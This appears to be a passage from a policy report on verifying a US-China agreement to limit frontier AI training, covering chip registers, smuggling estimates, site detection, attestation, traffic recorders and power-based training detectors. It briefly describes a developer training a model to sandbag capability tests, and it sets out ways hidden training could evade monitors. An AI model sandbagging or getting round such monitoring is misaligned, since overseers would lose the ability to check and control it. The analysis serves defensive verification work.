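### The 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

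The strictest of three recent proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity if companies build it before they know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty combines a research ban with a cap low enough to stop frontier training, but allows existing models to stay in use.

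The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the running example. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the draft's limit. For further training of existing models, the limit is 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones are not subject to oversight. Developers must count operations either in the format they used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a company can't lower its count by training in an 8-bit format.

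Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Governments have 120 days to submit a register that lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days.

The figure of 16 fits the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in an 8-bit format at half their full speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore do a run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

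The running example's threshold is 100 times higher, so by the same method a cluster would need at least about 1,600 H100s to reach it within two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A higher threshold is therefore easier to verify, but it also lets countries train more capable models.

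Developers who wanted approval for a medium-sized run would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all their training code and data, and a copy of the model on request. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and approve the run in writing before it began. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical staff would pass everything they received to both governments unfiltered. A Chinese laboratory could easily conclude that asking for approval meant giving its methods to the Americans.

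The research ban covers work that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or enable training outside monitored sites. To verify it, the two governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that the code for approved runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method could come from banned research.

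Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But a government that wanted to cheat could also recruit from the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, or from the millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

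The draft has a serious weakness in how it handles suspected violations. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so if American analysts suspected a warehouse in Inner Mongolia, China could block the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Negotiators who adopt the rest of the draft should change this consensus rule.

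### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendations as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo is one of its six authors. *AI 2040* recommends the deal itself and presents the deal's later effects in the story as predictions.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan starts with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then temporarily stops training new models, probably with checks that chips are doing only inference. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would gain control of the chips by jointly supervising the supply of new ones, tracing the existing ones and moving almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The post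 estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on model capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, then hold it for about a decade once models are roughly as capable as the best human experts. Data centres that train AI must report basic information, such as the size of their runs, in a public database, and it must be possible to prove that they run the code they claim to run, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. Plan A goes further than the MIRI draft by also making AI research public, and it lets each side destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal breaks down.

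The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips. The team is not very confident in this modelling. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

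Even if the estimate is right, that many hidden chips would defeat the ban in the running example. If China had ten million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5% of them, those 150,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days at full 16-bit speed. Plan A could survive this because it aims to stop either side from winning a race in secret. Negotiators need to choose between the aims of the ban and Plan A before they can say how complete a list of chips must be.

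*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A as half a deal. Plan A describes in detail how to make all computing visible to governments but, according to the critique, has no procedure for making decisions. That is a real gap, because the two governments would have to keep agreeing on when to raise the plan's ceiling. The MIRI draft has such a procedure. Its chief official can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

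### The American, Chinese and European paper

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, and their abstract proposes no threshold or pause. They examine how governments could turn their goals for AI into concrete claims, and discuss three complementary ways to verify those claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, when the next round of the official dialogue was due.

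The three approaches could work together in the running example. For oversight, inspectors could visit a site and read the operator's training logs. For proof, chips could produce a cryptographic record of how much computing they had done without revealing the code. For infrastructure, monitoring equipment in the data centre could measure its power use and network traffic. Each could make up for some of the others' limits. Inspectors may see too much, an undeclared chip will not supply a proof, and a power meter cannot identify which model the chips are training.

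Proof appeals to both sides because it could reduce what they have to reveal. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Doing this for whole data centres would take new equipment. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can process sensitive records privately.

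Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and call for more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Their paper is the least complete as a design for an agreement, but it is the closest to what the two governments are doing now because it doesn't depend on either of them accepting a limit.

### Why capability is harder to check than compute

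Governments care about computing mainly because of what the resulting models can do. They could try to limit this directly, for example by agreeing that neither country will build a model that can attack a power grid without human help. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it. Inspectors can count operations during a training run and stop it at the threshold, but they can test for a dangerous ability only once a model exists, and by then someone may have copied it.

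The tests are also hard to interpret. If a model fails to plan an attack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A developer who wanted to cheat could train it to do badly on anything that looked like a test. Inspectors would need extensive access to the model to rule this out, and the model is what the developer most wants to protect.

An agreement could also be based on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international approval of safety cases as a possible ideal, but proposes limits on training compute instead because AI safety is still so poorly understood. Capability tests could support a more modest promise. Dong wants developers to test rigorously for the most troubling abilities,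 such as writing attack code, before they release a model. Two governments could agree to run the same tests and exchange the results, though failing to find an ability would be weak evidence that the model lacked it.

A compute limit is easier to check but leaves a good deal uncovered. The largest gap comes from better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a legal run of just under 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that needs almost 9 × 10²⁶ today. To keep the limit equally strict, the two governments would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the minimum size of a registered cluster from about 1,600 H100s to fewer than 180. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about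 two years' worth of computing by itself. Such progress is the main reason the MIRI draft bans research as well as large runs.

Another gap is the use of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and published the weights of many of them, so no agreement could recall every copy. Limits on further training would stop large modifications, but people could still use the models harmfully. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous, such as research into superintelligence. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this gap to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agreement made now would have more reason to control inference too.

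Finally, a limit on training does little to restrict AI in weapons, because a drone can carry a small model trained with far less computing than any threshold discussed here. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Neither army is likely to let the other examine the software in its drones.

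## Counting the chips and looking for undeclared ones

To check a ban on undeclared training runs, each government needs an accurate and complete list of the other's AI chips. Inspectors would start with the host's declaration, compare it with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips, and then count the chips at the listed sites. Then they would have to look for undeclared sites, which nuclear inspectors failed to do in Iraq.

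### Declaring chips and sites

A useful declaration would list sites and chips in the same detail as the MIRI draft's register, and name each site's owner. Plan A would collect this information through domestic regulation. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The post compares these rules to the American system for tracking addictive medicines such as Xanax and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent. The paperwork may well be that ordinary, but American pharmacies report to their own government, whereas a chip register would also go to a rival government that might one day want to attack the sites it lists.

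The most sensitive entries would be the government's own chips. The US government approved a secret $9 billion package to buy AI chips and infrastructure for agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. A complete American declaration would have to include those chips. China would face the same difficulty with its army, which is acquiring advanced American chips, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis of thousands of published Chinese military procurement documents.

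China would have another reason to leave chips out of its declaration, because smugglers brought many of them into the country in breach of US export controls. A Chinese company that declared such chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date. US policy provides a partial precedent. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported that Commerce Department guidance would let firms that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice.

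### Matching the list with production and sales

Inspectors can estimate how many chips a country ought to have:

expected chips = chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped

If the records suggest that China should have 2 million chips of some type and it declares 1.9 million, it has to account for the other 100,000. They may be in a warehouse, on a ship or in a hidden data centre, or the records may be wrong.

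Few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes production easier to track. *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. The US and Chinese governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories to check. The post describes this as easy because every factory is in the United States, China or a "client state". This understates the difficulty in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan's government would have to open its most important company's plants to auditors who answer partly to Beijing.

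The auditors would also be close to valuable secrets. A factory makes many chips on each disc of silicon, called a wafer, and the share that work is its *yield*. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large AI chips each, it produces 360,000 working chips at a 60% yield and 420,000 at 70%. An auditor who counted only wafers would be unsure about that difference of 60,000 chips, but SMIC would not want to reveal its yield, since that would show the US government how well its restrictions on chipmaking equipment are working. The auditor could instead count finished chips as they leave and watch the factory destroy the rejects. Purchases of the fast memory that goes into each AI chip would provide a second count.

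Sales records have to trace each chip from the factory through distributors and server assemblers to a particular building. Manufacturers would have to show the auditors their customer lists, order sizes and delivery addresses, though they could black out prices. For chips already sold, these records are the only way to match a chip with a building without searching for the chip.

### What smuggling shows about existing records

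Recent smuggling cases suggest that sales records often stop at a middleman. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and two cases make up almost 90% of the total.

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on towards China. In the indictment, they state outright only that $510 million worth arrived there. They also say the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. The sales records could have identified the buyer correctly and still been useless for finding the servers, but a visit to the buyer would have shown that something was wrong.

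Someone did make that comparison in the other large case, which involved Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these went to China, so a mismatch like this is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove smuggling. It would also be difficult to establish who was responsible, since Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade.

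Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If all 300,000 known chips had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. To narrow the range, Epoch AI discounts doubtful allegations and makes a separate estimate by multiplying the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, although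 both rely heavily on press reports and draw on some of the same cases.

Trade records reveal much less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or around half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case.

Two governments working together could track chips better than this. American investigators are trying to trace chips against the wishes of the Chinese buyers, who have good reason to hide their purchases. Under an agreement, China would have promised to make those buyers declare their chips. The smuggling figures therefore show how bad the records would be if China did not cooperate, and how little Washington could rely on those records to check whether China had kept its promise.

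### Counting, tagging and sealing

At a declared site, inspectors have to enter the computer halls, count the servers and read serial numbers. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, so a site with 50,000 chips would have 6,250 servers. Inspectors could count all of these by eye and open a random sample to check the contents. If the contents of 1% of the servers did not match the declaration, a sample of about 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The operator would have to shut down the servers in the sample, and the inspectors would see how it arranges its racks, cables and cooling.

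AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data centre staff, question employees and check the hardware by hand, as inspectors do in nuclear power stations and banks. It argues that this would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible inside the buildings where the inspectors work, but they would learn about other buildings only if somebody told them.

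A count is valid only for the day it is made. To stop a host from showing the same chips at two sites, inspectors can visit both at the same time or attach numbered tags that break when removed. If the racks are then sealed, inspectors don't have to recount everything at the next visit, but each repair must be logged, and the broken chip must stay in storage until inspectors have recorded it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also lists chips that automatically report their location, but says nobody has yet established how well some of these hardware methods work in practice.

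### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Construction is probably the best sign of a large undeclared site. Satellites can photograph the building, its grid connection and its cooling equipment, often months before the chips arrive. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, and infrared cameras are particularly promising because chips give off so much heat. The IAEA already uses satellite pictures to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections.

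Satellite pictures are less good at showing what a building is for, because ordinary data centres and many factories also need power and cooling. In May 2025 the security firm Strider (2025) announced that it had documented a Chinese programme to build more than 250 AI data centres. Of the 207 it identified as belonging to Chinese organisations, 106 were operating. This suggests that outsiders can find many sites, but a list of buildings does not show how many chips each one holds or how many buildings Strider missed.

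Electricity use can give a rough idea of the number of chips. A building that draws 40 megawatts could hold about 29,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other overheads. If it has Nvidia's more efficient B200 chips instead, the same power could supply about 50,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate from power alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost two, even with an exact meter reading. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, such measurements would probably reveal only large violations. Getting the reading may also require espionage, unless the agreement lets inspectors install meters.

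Suspicious chip purchases can justify opening an investigation. Customs officers can look for a region that imports far more chips than its declared sites need, and banks can report unusual payments to chip suppliers. WorldECR (2025) reported that US Commerce Department guidance listed eleven kinds of behaviour that could indicate a diverted order. These signs help only if someone checks them, and many of the companies that show them will be innocent. They also reveal little about chips that a country makes and installs at home, so China's chip factories need auditors.

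Builders, electricians, engineers and neighbours of a large site may be able to supply evidence that no sensor can, such as the purpose of a building. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with legal protection and a safe place to live. But a determined government can stop its employees from contacting foreigners, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military site would risk far more than a banker in New York. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular interviews with staff, which give potential informants a reason to meet an inspector. Interviews help only if inspectors know whom to ask for, and a host can coach its staff. A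 tip that includes a location a satellite can check is much more useful than a general accusation.

Spies and intercepted communications might expose a site that gives off none of these signs, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often they would. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that the methods a state can use alone give only a rough picture of another state's investment in computing and power. These methods also work better against the more open country. Chinese analysts can read American planning applications and local newspapers, while independent researchers struggle to follow even the largest Chinese companies.

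Using several methods together raises the chance of finding an undeclared site, but by less than if the methods were independent, because a government that carefully hides one kind of evidence will usually hide the others carefully too. If satellites, customs records and informants each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and the three were independent, all of them would miss it one time in eight. The actual chance would usually be higher.

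All these signs weaken as sites get smaller. A few hundred chips in an office building need no new substation and only a small staff, so a country's scattered older chips are harder to account for than its newest large data centres.

### The size of a hidden project

In one version of Plan A's story, China has a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. A 1% error in the world's accounts would be 2 million H100-equivalents, four times the size of the project, so accounts with that error could miss the project completely.

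Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing that 500,000 chips are missing, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when none are. If the errors in their count are random and normally distributed, the standard deviation can be at most 500,000 divided by 3.3, or about 150,000 chips. For a worldwide count, that is an error of less than 0.1%, which looks unachievable.

A separate account for China would be easier because it would cover fewer chips, but estimates of China's share vary. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If the two countries held all the world's chips in that ratio, China would have about 12 million of the 200 million. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that gives China 15% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers.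 The same share of all chips would be 30 million. The table assumes that these 2026 shares still hold in 2029.

| Account | Total H100-equivalents | Hidden project's share | Largest workable error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 200 million | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| China, at 15% of the world | 30 million | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| China, at one-seventeenth | 12 million | 4.2% | 1.3% |

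Inspectors might count chips with an error of about 1% if the makers kept good records from the start. Smuggling is the obstacle, because a count for China alone depends on knowing how many chips crossed its border. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of that number up to 2025 differ by 1.3 million, more than twice the size of the hidden project.

Chinese inspectors would have a harder job with the American account, which is far larger. The secret $9 billion for the intelligence agencies would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, if the agencies spent all of it on servers. An American declaration that left them out could have a gap almost as big as Plan A's hidden Chinese project.

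The project should be easier to find by its electricity use. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it would draw 700 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. It would need less power with current chips. The figures in Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply that one B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the project would need 200,000 B200s. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 1,000 watts. If overheads double that, as they do in the H100 figure, the project would draw 400 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Newer Nvidia chips will reduce this further, while Huawei's chips would raise it because they do less work per watt.

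Even 700 megawatts would not stand out in national statistics, since it comes to about 6 terawatt-hours a year and China generates around 10,000. Only someone looking in the right place would notice the project, and it would be harder to notice if it were spread over several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

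### How Plan A lives with a hidden project

Plan A could meet its target of tracing 98.5% of chips without finding this project. If the percentage refers to the world's 200 million chips, the target leaves 3 million untraced, enough for six such projects. Plan A estimates that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% of chips that the target leaves untraced roughly matches the pessimistic end of that range.

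The authors accept this because they expect the hidden project to be slow. About half of the world's chips would be doing AI research and development in the open, about 200 times as many as the project would have. Progress under the plan is also meant to come mainly from adding chips, since a hidden project could copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. The time gained depends on how fast the project could train a model. The authors think someone would very likely discover a project of this size anyway, though they are less sure of that. They are very confident that by 2040 the two governments would know that no such project existed, because they expect much better lie detectors and new ways to check computing without exposing secrets.

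Negotiators should not rely on lie detectors that do not exist yet. They should also agree on what the 98.5% refers to. *Introducing Plan A* applies it to China's chips alone and says the United States could audit at least that share. The remaining 1.5% would be 180,000 chips if China had 12 million, or 450,000 if it had 30 million. In either case, a hidden project of 500,000 chips would mean the target had not been met.

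### Whether anyone can reconstruct China's stock

*Introducing Plan A* is optimistic about tracing chips already in use. It argues that most are in enormous data centres that would be hard to hide, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

The public evidence is much less encouraging. A database of AI supercomputers from Epoch AI covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's computing power in such clusters in early 2025. For the chips that Nvidia designed for China, the figure was about 2%. These sales were legal, so Nvidia knew how many chips it had sold, but outside researchers could locate hardly any of them. China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of one model, the H20, before the United States restricted it in April 2025.

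Chips that companies own abroad further complicate the count. According to FDD, it was unclear how many chips Chinese companies had acquired through subsidiaries outside China, but orders from Southeast Asia, where many of those subsidiaries are, had surged over the previous year. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because it covers only hardware that physically entered China. An agreement would have to specify which country declares them.

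The two sides disagree partly because they have different investigators in mind. Epoch AI's researchers work from public sources, while Plan A assumes governments that can demand a manufacturer's records and send inspectors. Governments with those powers would find far more than 2%. They would have trouble with chips whose records lead to a front company, and would have to rely on what Chinese buyers admitted or find those chips themselves.

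Smuggled chips will make up a smaller share of the world's total as that total grows. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, the 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025 will be only 0.33% of them, and some will have worn out. But 660,000 is still more than the whole hidden project has in Plan A's story. The Chinese government would have to gather the chips from many private owners who earn money from them, and somebody might notice. Even so, Washington could not use the accounts to rule out a hidden project built from these chips.

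Manufacturers could start now to record where each new chip goes and check that it arrived, without waiting for a treaty. The earlier reliable records begin, the fewer chips there will be whose history inspectors have to reconstruct. For chips made before then, a realistic agreement would state a margin of error and set its limits on training so that a country could not gain much from chips within that margin.

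## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who have counted the chips at a declared site still have to find out what the chips are used for. In the earlier example, an American company used its 50,000 H100s for its declared run for about 69 of 100 days, and it says it used them to serve customers for the other 31. Chinese inspectors who visit a month later will see the same racks whether or not that is true. Unlike uranium enrichment, computations "do not leave physical traces", as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025).

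More frequent visits would help only a little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-site inspection as usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Inspectors therefore need equipment that collects evidence while the chips are running, or a way to rerun some of the chips' computations afterwards.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes *compute accounting*, in which an operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check the entries. The operator has to explain enough chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. In 100 days, 50,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 28 million of these at full 16-bit speed, so the company would have to account for about 77% of the total. Over a whole year, it would have to account for 94%, because unexplained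 hours add up.

### Attestation by the chip

A chip can report which software it loads if its maker has built in a secret key. When the server starts, the chip computes a *hash* of the software it is about to load and signs the hash with its key. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. An inspector then checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches software both governments have approved. Nvidia's Confidential Computing feature can also run approved code in a protected area without showing either side the other's data.

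Attestation proves which software a chip loaded. To show what the chip did next, the software has to keep and sign a log of its jobs. The host gives the inspectors the hashes and logs and has to let them examine the approved software, but the host's models and data can stay inside the protected area.

This works only if the key stays secret from a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Each side also has to trust the chip's maker, which would mean China relying on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of methods for checking how companies design and make chips. The survey found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

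*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, reports that some of these features are already common. But it also lists unsolved technical problems and warns that operators may have to replace insecure chips. Attestation is therefore more useful today against a customer who rents chips from a cloud company than against a government that owns them.

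### Recording network traffic

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, all of a data centre's outside connections pass through a separate device that records what enters and leaves. It hashes the data in each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre, gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the host can check that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.

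The host keeps the underlying data. If inspectors later ask for the traffic from a particular minute, the host has to produce files that match the hashes from that minute, so it cannot substitute a falsified version.

A host could also try to hide messages in the timing or addressing details of its packets. The recorder therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites any details that could carry a message. Some of those details have to be random for security, and neither government would let the other choose them. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two. Because each side can check the other's components this way, neither has to trust a processor the other controls.

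The record commits the host to one account of what data went in and out, but it doesn't show what the chips did in between. The host could still carry out a forbidden training run that the recorder doesn't capture, though it would then have to get the results out. Recorders on the links between chips could capture the training itself, and Cankaya and colleagues are studying them separately. Their current design assumes that inspectors watch the building closely enough to rule out any other connection. The host has to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires and produce samples on request.

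In June 2026 the recorder was still a design. A software simulation had handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits. The slow speed is probably not a serious obstacle, because companies already use similar components at full speed for other purposes. Nobody had yet tried to defeat a working device, which is a more important gap.

### Limits on the links between chips

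Inspectors can also restrict communication between chips. Thousands of chips can train one model only if they keep sharing the adjustments each has calculated, while a group of chips answering customers only needs to receive questions and send back text. Slow links between groups can therefore hinder large-scale training while still letting each group answer customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

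Training a model creates far more traffic than running one. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and that each token travels with about 200 bytes of packaging, so 128 chips need a link of about 51 megabytes per second. A model with a trillion weights produces around two terabytes of adjustments each training step. Sending them over the same link would take almost 11 hours, while a step in ordinary training takes seconds or minutes.

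A group of chips could still train a model by itself. At full 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the running example, but three months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. A stricter threshold therefore requires smaller groups.

Inspectors can use this method to show that a group of chips cannot efficiently join a larger training run, as long as they can check the cables and training still requires chips to exchange data frequently. The second condition is becoming less secure, because researchers are developing ways to train across distant sites with much less communication. The host has to reveal its wiring but none of its code. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, operators could likely introduce the limits with minor changes to existing technology. If so, this is probably the technical method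 closest to being ready for use.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues include link limits and limits on the number formats chips may use. Where no method gives enough assurance, their draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off. Negotiators could adopt the same fallback while the other methods are still in development.

### Power and other physical sensors

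The pattern of current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. In a training step, a chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Inference only runs the model. The update also produces a brief dip in the current, which makes training easier to recognise.

Researchers tested three detectors in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the chip's counters for power, temperature and activity. This does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool they cite adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. But the operator's software reports the readings, so the hardware would have to prevent it from falsifying them.

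Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200, a close relative of the H100. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip, but recorded the current during permitted work and had the detector flag anything else, rather than teaching it to recognise training.

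| Test | Signal | Results on ordinary work | Results on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% correct, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% correct for the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% correct | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
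| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows, and all 188 hidden episodes in continuous monitoring |

These are good results for a first year of tests, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. But the false alarm rates would be a problem at a large site. If 50,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 5,700 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

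Kimpson's rate is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and did inference for less than half an hour. He used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which he wrote with Baker and Graham, covers whole data centres, but its power readings come from a mathematical model.

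Kimpson's method depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recording and regularly test the detector on known training runs, though a detector that passes these tests can still miss other hidden work.

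These detectors look for the kind of work a chip is doing. Measuring the amount is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out. Put simply:

most hidden operations = unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The unexplained energy is large because the energy per operation varies so much. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even when the inspectors knew the declared work used a 16-bit format, an operation could use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The gap of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation would be enough for about two hidden operations at the lowest measured energy, 0.51 picojoules each.

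After allowing for uncertain idle power and the chip's limited speed, the researchers found that a meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, and in a trial the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

If inspectors also re-ran the declared work to measure its energy use, the upper limit would fall to 34%. But they would need to know how fast the host's chip was running, and no method of observing that is ready. Without that information, the limit stays near 100%. Further assumptions about the chip's idle power and the type of hidden work reduce the limit to 5.9%. If these percentages applied to the site with 50,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, the hidden work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days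 at 116%, 68 days at 34% and 13 months at 5.9%.

Power meter readings are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The host reveals relatively little, mainly its pattern of power use, but has to let inspectors install their own sensors and protect them from tampering.

### When inference looks like training

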